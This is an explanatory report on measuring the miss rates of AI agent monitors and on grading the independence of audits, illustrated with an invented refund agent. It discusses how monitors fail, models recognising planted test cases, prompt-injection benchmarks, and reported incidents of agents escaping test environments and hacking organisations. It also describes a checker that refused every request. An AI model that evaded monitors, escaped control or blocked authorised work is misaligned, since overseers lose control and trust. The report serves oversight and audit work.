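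Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of cases in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 600 reviews carry about as much information as 176 independent ones. The bound on wrong closures rises from 0.5% to about 1.7%. Kaur notes that the correction is an approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly when it is large.

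Even a random sample describes only the period it came from. If customers discover in December that the agent accepts an edited screenshot as proof of loss, a clean sample from November won't protect the retailer.

Sampling every action at the same rate also wastes effort on harmless ones. Suppose 1,000 of the invented company's million daily actions are deletions. A random sample of 3,000 actions would include about three deletions, which would provide almost no evidence about the actions that could do the most damage. If staff instead review 300 deletions a day for ten days and find no violations, they can put the violation rate among deletions below about 1 in 1,000.

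Estimates of total mistakes have to account for different sampling rates. The retailer reviews 20% of closed complaints but only 5% of ordinary refunds, so each mistake found in the complaints sample represents about five overall, while each one found in the refunds sample represents about 20. Adding up the mistakes without adjusting for this would make the refunds look better than they are.

### Estimating the miss rate

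The most direct method is to plant cases with known answers. The retailer could add 100 invented complaints to the queue, including late parcels with vaguely worded tracking pages and orders that staff have already replaced. It would then count the improper refunds that get past the monitor and the reviewers, and cancel them during the two-hour hold. If five get through, the estimated miss rate is 5%, but with only 100 cases the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 11%.

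Planted cases test a check only on the mistakes that somebody thought to plant. They may also be unrealistic in ways that affect the result. Naagarajan and Streif tested a monitor that compared an agent's messages with those from successful runs. When they changed only the language model that played the customer, the monitor's score fell from 0.81 to 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note in the NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that some models can detect when they are being tested. A model-based monitor that recognises planted cases could do better on them than on real ones.

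In double review, two people check the same cases without seeing each other's answers. Suppose one employee finds eight wrongly closed cases, another finds six, and four appear on both lists. The first employee found four of the second's six, which suggests that the first misses about a third of them. The estimated total is therefore 8 × 6 / 4 = 12. The employees found ten between them, so they probably both missed about two.

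This calculation assumes that a mistake one reviewer finds is no easier than average for the other to find. In practice, reviewers tend to notice the same obvious mistakes and miss the same subtle ones. Anthropic's study of 1,053 planted commands, described earlier, can show how much this matters because every command was known to be dangerous. The published totals imply the following breakdown.

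| | People caught it | People missed it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier caught it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier missed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Somebody who knew only what the people and the classifier had caught would estimate a total of 143 × 937 / 137, or 978 dangerous commands. That implies both missed about 35, but they actually missed 110. The underestimate is worse if one reviewer can see the other's answers, as with the incident registry.

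The operator can also compare the monitor's alerts with incidents that people reported separately, as OpenAI did with its employees' reports. This comparison has a similar bias, because the monitor may miss more of the incidents that people don't notice. In the Anthropic study, the classifier missed only 4% of the commands that people had noticed, but 11% of all the dangerous commands. Its 17% miss rate on real overeager actions may also be too low, because Anthropic collected those 52 cases from actions that an employee had refused or that somebody had flagged afterwards.

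At the retailer, separate reports would also be skewed towards underpayments. A customer who doesn't get a refund may complain, but one who gets $520 for a camera, or both a refund and a replacement kettle, has little reason to. The retailer could use complaints to estimate how often its checks miss underpayments, but to estimate how often they miss overpayments, it would need planted cases or payment records.

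### Misses caused by unwritten rules

A high miss rate doesn't always mean the monitor is bad. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the automatic permission checkers of three coding agents on routine operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
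| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Codex's checker blocked a smaller share of the out-of-scope actions (7%) than of the authorised ones. But 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the earlier tool results. For example, one user asked an agent to delete old files but didn't say to delete only the user's own. When the researchers added a sentence stating the permitted scope and rechecked the same actions, miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the share of authorised actions blocked fell to 2–3%. Real operators would probably gain less, because they would have to think of the rules themselves, whereas the researchers wrote these sentences from the answer key.

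The retailer should therefore sort its misses by cause. If the monitor approved a refund for a late parcel despite a written rule against such refunds, the retailer needs a better monitor or better evidence to give it. If nobody had written a rule about replaced parcels, the retailer needs to fix the specification first.

In the same study, Yang and colleagues had the Claude Code checker judge the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times. It missed 13, 10 and 16 of them, so one run isn't enough. A stronger model then appeared to reduce the misses from ten to one, but it had refused every request in the checker's second stage, and the product treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134. The miss rate alone would have made the stronger model look like a great improvement, so tests should also measure wrongful blocks.

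### What test suites leave out

Public test suites are easy to run, but they may not include the failures an operator most needs to catch. *InjecAgent* (2024) combines 17 user tasks with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 prompt-injection cases. Kumar and colleagues compared these cases with their registry of real incidents, which has 12 attack surfaces, or kinds of system involved in an event. They matched the cases to three of those surfaces: office assistants, browser agents and coding agents. Every *InjecAgent* case requires an attacker, but 92 of the registry's records describe failures without one.

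The suite also provides less evidence than its number of cases suggests, because each user task appears 62 times. If results for the same task had a correlation of 0.1, the 1,054 cases would provide about as much evidence as 150 independent ones.

An agent could pass every InjecAgent case and still wrongly refund the late lamp, because that failure doesn't involve an attacker. To cover such failures, Kumar and colleagues suggest varying the workload, the state of the system, the agent's permissions and its recovery from errors. For example, the retailer could take the tracking page offline, add a replacement to an order, leave an unrelated payment key where the agent can find it, or interrupt a refund halfway through.

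AgentTrust, an open-source tool that Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) introduced in August, tests whether an agent stays within its declared capabilities. It reads the agent's description of itself and generates three kinds of request. For an agent that looks up current weather, these could be:

- **In scope:** the weather in Paris.
- **Out of scope:** scheduling a meeting.
- **Near miss:** how much snow Boston had last winter, which is about weather but not current conditions.

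A language model scores each reply from 0 to 1. If AgentTrust has access to the agent's records, it also checks which tools the agent used. It can then catch an agent that refuses a request after using an undeclared tool, or one that answers a weather question from memory. Using a declared tool on an out-of-scope request halves the score for that reply, and a single use of an undeclared tool reduces the agent's whole score to zero.

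Red Hat reports that violations cluster at near misses, but gives no violation rates and no error rates for AgentTrust itself. The tool tests only single exchanges, so it would not find an agent that gradually gives in to a persistent customer. Red Hat also acknowledges that the judging model may have the same weaknesses as the agent, and that agents with dozens of tools are harder to test.

The near-miss requests would suit the refund agent, for which a refund request for a late parcel is a near miss and one for a lost parcel is in scope. But the agent has to open the tracking page to tell them apart, and AgentTrust penalises tool use on near misses, so it could give a correct refusal a lower score. AgentTrust would probably pass the camera refunds, because the request was in scope and the agent used only declared tools. The retailer would need to adjust the scoring and add tests based on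 its own specification.

### When to measure again

Error rates apply only to the system tested. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on robots and other physical systems, lists changes that can invalidate earlier tests, including new models, tools, users and rules about authority. It suggests targeted tests for minor changes and a wider evaluation when core behaviour or authority changes.

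| Change | What could go wrong | What to measure again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model of the agent or monitor | Either could interpret the same text differently | All error rates, and any baseline of normal behaviour |
| Prompt or specification | A new sentence changes how the agent reads an old limit | Planted cases for the changed rule, plus all high-risk cases |
| Tools or permissions | The agent can make mistakes that nobody has tested | Cases for the new tool, alone and combined with existing ones |
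| Data | The courier rewords its tracking page, or a holiday brings unusual orders | A fresh sample of real cases, and planted cases in the new format |

Testing only the part of an agent that changed can miss problems, so an operator should test the complete configuration it plans to run. In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose prompts, memory, skills and tools change over time. In one of their examples, a prompt update adds Bob to a group of authorised users, and a memory update adds a bank account that the group can use. Each update is safe alone, but together they give Bob access to the account. The researchers found 43 pairs of updates that were safe separately but unsafe together, including 22 of the 157 eligible pairs in one set of banking tasks. They also found 18 unsafe groups of three in which every smaller combination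 was safe.

*RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a fixed set of old cases and a set of new ones. On the fixed set, the operator can calculate the percentage of cases in which the old and new versions choose different outcomes. If the retailer keeps 500 past complaints and the two versions differ on whether to refund, refuse or escalate in 15 of them, the figure is 3%, and an employee can read those 15 to see whether the new decisions are better. The retailer should also compare refund amounts, because a change from a correct $90 refund to an incorrect $150 one would not count as a different outcome.

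Nobody has established how often to repeat these measurements when nothing has visibly changed. Rao and colleagues list the best schedule for monitoring as an open question. For a rented agent, the retailer could run a small fixed set of cases every night to catch unannounced changes. It should run each case several times before drawing a conclusion, because an unchanged model can give different answers on different nights.

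## Having the evidence audited independently

A retailer that measures its checks carefully can still have trouble convincing others that they work. Suppose its insurer hears about the camera refunds and asks for proof that the refund agent no longer pays more than $200 per parcel. The retailer sends a dashboard screenshot showing no violations in November. The insurer can't tell whether the agent kept to the limit, the monitor stopped working, or somebody removed the violations.

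Monitors sometimes stop working without anyone noticing. While building their own system, Oswal and Cadeddu had a verifier that checked nothing for fifty days but showed its status as ready the whole time. The status was based on the absence of errors, and the verifier produced none because it was disconnected. A dashboard is more informative if it also shows how many records the monitor examined and when it last caught a planted violation.

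But the retailer would still be writing, storing and displaying the record of its own conduct. Oswal and Cadeddu consider such a record adequate for debugging but not for a dispute. A court might well admit it as evidence, but the other side could point out that the retailer could have edited it and chose which parts to produce. An outside auditor can get records from companies the retailer doesn't control, such as the payment provider, run its own tests, and refuse to sign.

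### Three kinds of independence

Auditors usually treat independence as a yes-or-no question about people and money. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) argue in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that this isn't enough for AI agents. Their Independence-Graded Audit Protocol, first published in September, grades three kinds of independence from 0 to 3.

| Grade | Parties: who controls the auditor? | Systems: what do agent and auditor share? | Evidence: who could have altered it unnoticed? |
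| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | The same model, safeguards, tools and hosting | The agent, which wrote the account itself |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | The operator or supplier, which keeps ordinary logs |
| 2 | A separate firm that the audited company pays | At most a cloud service | Only somebody who falsified a record before signing it |
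| 3 | An auditor that a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays | No AI component, and the auditor gets its data separately | Only somebody who broke the protected hardware that produced it |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because someone can get an undeserved good report by exploiting a single weakness. A captured auditor can approve anything, an auditor with the agent's blind spots misses the same mistakes, and altered evidence can support any conclusion.

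The protocol has seven steps. For the refund agent, they would work as follows:

1. **Inventory.** The auditor lists the agent's credentials, tools and delegation chain, does the same for any AI the auditor uses, and compares the lists with the identity provider and the secret store.
2. **Control and payment.** The auditor maps who deploys, pays, hosts and can instruct each party, using contracts and payment records.
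3. **Shared systems.** The auditor compares the models, tools, safeguards and hosting on both sides. Only the configuration actually running counts, because a product can load fewer safety rules than its name and version suggest.
4. **Evidence.** For every record the opinion relies on, the auditor notes who could have altered it, which refunds it covers, what it leaves out and why.
5. **Behavioural probing.** The auditor tests the agent with difficult cases and prompt injections, from systems that differ from the agent's.
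6. **Opinion.** A named person with the authority to withhold the opinion signs it. AI can gather evidence but can't issue the opinion.
7. **Report.** The auditor publishes the opinion and all three grades, together with its own miss rate and false positive rate if anyone has measured them.

### Two audits of the refund agent

Suppose the retailer rents the agent from a supplier. The supplier offers an audit in which another of its teams uses a second AI agent, built on the same model, to review the supplier's logs. The retailer could instead hire an outside firm that uses a different developer's model and its own software. That firm would read a signed log from the retailer's gate and check the log against hashes the firm had received every hour.

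| | Supplier's own AI | Outside firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parties | 1 | 2 |
| Systems | 0 | 2 |
| Evidence | 1 | 2 |
| Overall grade | 0 | 2 |

The supplier's AI might well approve the lamp refund, because it runs on the same model that treated the delay as a loss. The outside firm could have a person read every case in which the courier's page doesn't contain the word "lost", and add up the refunds for each order to find the $520 refunded for the camera. But even a completely independent auditor can't call the camera refunds a violation unless the specification limits refunds per parcel.

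The outside firm could easily lose its grade of 2. If the supplier won't disclose its model, the protocol caps the systems grade at 1, because the firm can't show that its own model is different. The evidence grade is that of the weakest record the opinion relies on, so citing the supplier's unsigned logs would also reduce it to 1. The protocol has no obvious grade for the payment provider's list of refunds, which may be unsigned but is beyond the retailer's and the supplier's power to alter.

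### Why more copies of one model don't help much

Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a formula from reliability engineering to explain the low grade for shared systems. Let γ be the probability that a shared blind spot hides a mistake from every auditor, and q the probability that an auditor otherwise misses it for reasons of its own. The probability that k auditors all miss the mistake is:

γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ

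Suppose each copy of the model misses 10% of mistakes when it audits, including 9% that every copy misses because of shared blind spots. Adding copies shrinks qᵏ towards zero but leaves γ at 9%, so a hundred copies together still miss 9% of mistakes. Two unrelated reviewers who each miss 10% would together miss only 1%.

Having a different developer's model audit the evidence helps less than one might expect. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about as much independent judgment as two votes would. A fixed program, such as one that adds up refunds, doesn't share a model's blind spots, but it checks only what its author thought of.

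The 9% limit is an assumption. Taiko Toeda, who replicated the calculations, pointed out that data on pairs of reviewers can't show whether both miss a mistake because they share a blind spot or because the mistake is hard to find. If the mistakes are just hard to find, enough extra reviewers would find them.

### What the researchers tested

Ghanem and Al-Bander have not yet tested the protocol on a real agent. They calculated how often various audits would find and report faults that an invoice-checking agent had missed. The faults were a prompt injection in a supplier's note, a duplicate invoice with altered payment details, a log that an operator had rewritten, and secret coordination between the agent and the auditing AI. The last column below gives each audit's result for the fault it handled worst.

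| Audit | Grades (parties, systems, evidence) | Overall grade | Faults found and reported, worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal team, agent's own model, ordinary logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Outside firm, agent's own model, signed logs | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% |
| Internal team, separate systems, hardware-protected records | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% |
| Regulator's auditor, separate systems, ordinary logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 0% |
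| Outside firm, another developer's model, signed logs | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 45.8% |

The researchers chose the inputs behind these percentages, such as a 60% chance that an internal team reports a fault it finds, so the percentages aren't estimates for real audits. The audit in the top row, which has the same grades as the supplier's audit of the refund agent, finds 5.9% of the injections and duplicate invoices. With other plausible inputs, that figure ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. The zeros follow from the assumption that ordinary logs contain no usable trace of rewriting or secret coordination, so they don't depend on these inputs.

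In these results, an internal team with an overall grade of 1 does better than an outside firm with a grade of 2. A buyer should therefore ask for all three grades. Changing the auditor's systems may also be a better first step than paying for a different auditor. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest minimum grades for low-risk, high-risk and safety-critical agents, but they call these grades placeholders.

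The only reported outside use of the protocol is by Certisyn, a verification company that graded its own records. Certisyn excluded 82 web addresses from its register because its software might have read only part of each page. Since a signed hash of part of a page is evidence about only that part, the protocol now requires auditors to state what each record covers.

### Proof that a control stopped an action

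The audit protocol grades evidence, while Oswal and Cadeddu's Five Primitives scheme describes a system that produces it. An auditor could use all five parts.

| Primitive | Question it answers | Audit step that needs the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discovery | Does the operator know this agent exists? | Inventory |
| Identity | Which agent is it, provably? | Inventory |
| Governance | May it take this action? | Behavioural probing |
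| Attestation | What happened, in a form that others can check? | Evidence |
| Supply chain | What is the agent made of, and has that changed? | Shared systems |

Attestation is meant to answer customers who ask whether a vendor's system actually stopped an action. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that an answer from the vendor's own software is worth little. In their design, every decision to allow or refuse an action goes into a signed log. The customer exports the records and checks them with a separate tool, without using the vendor's systems. The export must state the period it covers and whether it is complete, and it must be marked incomplete if that can't be determined. Comparing the log with an earlier export would also reveal any later rewriting.

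A signed refusal proves that the gate refused a request, but it doesn't prove that no money was paid. If the gate held the $340 refund for the lens at 10:02 and the refund was approved at 10:09, an auditor should also confirm that the payment provider recorded no refund for that order before the approval. The auditor can also run a test by making the agent request a forbidden refund, then checking that the log contains the refusal and that the provider recorded no refund.

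Oswal and Cadeddu report no measured results from their system, which runs in a few private pilots. The supply-chain part exists only as a separate tool, so the system would not detect if somebody changed what the agent does by editing the description of one of the agent's tools.

### What the law requires

Most of the detailed duties in the EU's AI Act that are relevant to agents cover only systems the Act classes as high-risk, and these duties do not apply yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) amended the Act to postpone them. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

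| Applies from | Duties | Refund agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency, under Article 50 | Covered |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III | Not covered |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, under Annex I | Not covered |

The law firms Cobalt and Cuatrecasas confirm the 2026 and 2027 dates, and Ghanem and Al-Bander give the one for 2028.

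For high-risk systems, Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires automatic logs and Article 14 requires human oversight. Under Article 26, deployers (the Act's term for operators) must monitor how the system works, keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and assign competent people to oversee the system. As Ghanem and Al-Bander point out, Article 12 doesn't require logs that reveal later edits. And for most Annex III uses, Article 43 lets the system's provider assess its own compliance. So even after December 2027, the Act will often not require an outside auditor.

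*EU AI Omnibus*, a summary, lists biometrics, critical infrastructure, recruitment, the evaluation of employees and access to education among the areas in Annex III. Handling claims for lost parcels isn't in the annex, and neither is ordinary coding of the kind PocketOS's agent did. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be covered, and one that the retailer used to evaluate its customer-service staff could be too. Article 50 applies to the refund agent regardless of risk, and requires the agent's provider to make sure customers know they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious.

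Singapore has promoted voluntary guidance. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) reported the results of an expert meeting that Singapore organised in May. A companion report on managing agents sets out ten principles, including auditability, least privilege, traceable identity and human oversight. Bengio and colleagues also call for research on how to verify oversight that companies have handed to AI, which is the problem with the supplier's audit.

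US federal guidance is also mostly voluntary and focuses on the most powerful models. In June, President Trump signed an order for the government to examine such models for national security risks before release, but developers can decline, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. NIST's project on agent identity, described earlier, is still being planned. Some local law is stricter. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, although Ghanem and Al-Bander note that it defines independence only in terms of the parties.

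### Audits and investigations of AI developers

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Both commitments implement a voluntary accord the companies signed in September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains that the auditor will assess whether a company's controls on its most advanced models work, including those meant to stop models from hacking other systems.

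The agreement sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. If each company hires and pays its own auditor, the arrangement would score at most 2 for the independence of the parties under the audit protocol. A good result could reassure the retailer about the model inside its agent, but not about the retailer's own instructions, permissions or data, which caused the camera refund.

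The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations would concern incidents in which the companies' agents escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. A Commission spokesperson says the Commission has only requested information and is assessing the replies, although some October coverage, including *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), described an investigation as already under way.

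The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, which happened during testing, because the Act exempts research. Even if the Commission wins that argument, its investigations would concern how two developers handled the risks of their own models, so a business whose agent overpays customers would still have to discover the overpayments itself.

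### Objections to independent audits

For many agents, an independent audit isn't worth the cost. Oswal and Cadeddu say that simple checks inside the agent's own software are enough if the agent has a few fixed actions, works within one organisation and never has to satisfy an outsider. The refund agent has to satisfy an insurer, but most of its audit could be cheap. It makes 150 refunds a day, and a program can compare a month's 4,500 refunds with the records of the courier and the payment provider. If 2% don't match, a person has 90 cases to read, which takes seven and a half hours at five minutes each. Setting up the signed log would probably cost more than reading the cases.

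Confidentiality is a harder problem. Stronger evidence usually requires keeping more personal data for longer, and Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend protecting only the records that the opinion relies on. The outside firm can check totals from order numbers and amounts alone, but it has to read the conversation to judge whether the agent misled a customer. The retailer could let the firm read a sample on the retailer's premises. If the agent deals with another company's agent, the firm may have no right to see that company's records, and Reid and colleagues warn that some failures between companies fall outside any single organisation's controls.

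There are also few qualified auditors. Ghanem and Al-Bander write that fully independent auditors, their grade 3, "barely exist". An international standard from 2025 sets requirements for firms that certify how organisations manage AI, but it covers only the independence of the parties. Established audit firms may not be ready either, since the UK's audit regulator found that none of the six largest formally monitored how their automated tools affected audit quality. The retailer can start with an internal team that uses separate systems and has access to the payment provider's records. That wouldn't satisfy every insurer, but it would probably find more mistakes than an outside firm that ran the supplier's model.

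The most serious objection is that audits become a formality. Under the UK government's new risk guidance for public bodies, a team can record independent testing as done and lower its risk score, even if the testers used the same model as the agent and the operator could rewrite the logs. Grades would expose this case, but companies could learn to collect good grades. Ghanem and Al-Bander also accept that a high grade can't make up for auditors asking the wrong questions. The insurer could reduce the risk by having the auditor submit some improper claims without warning the retailer and report how many the agent paid.
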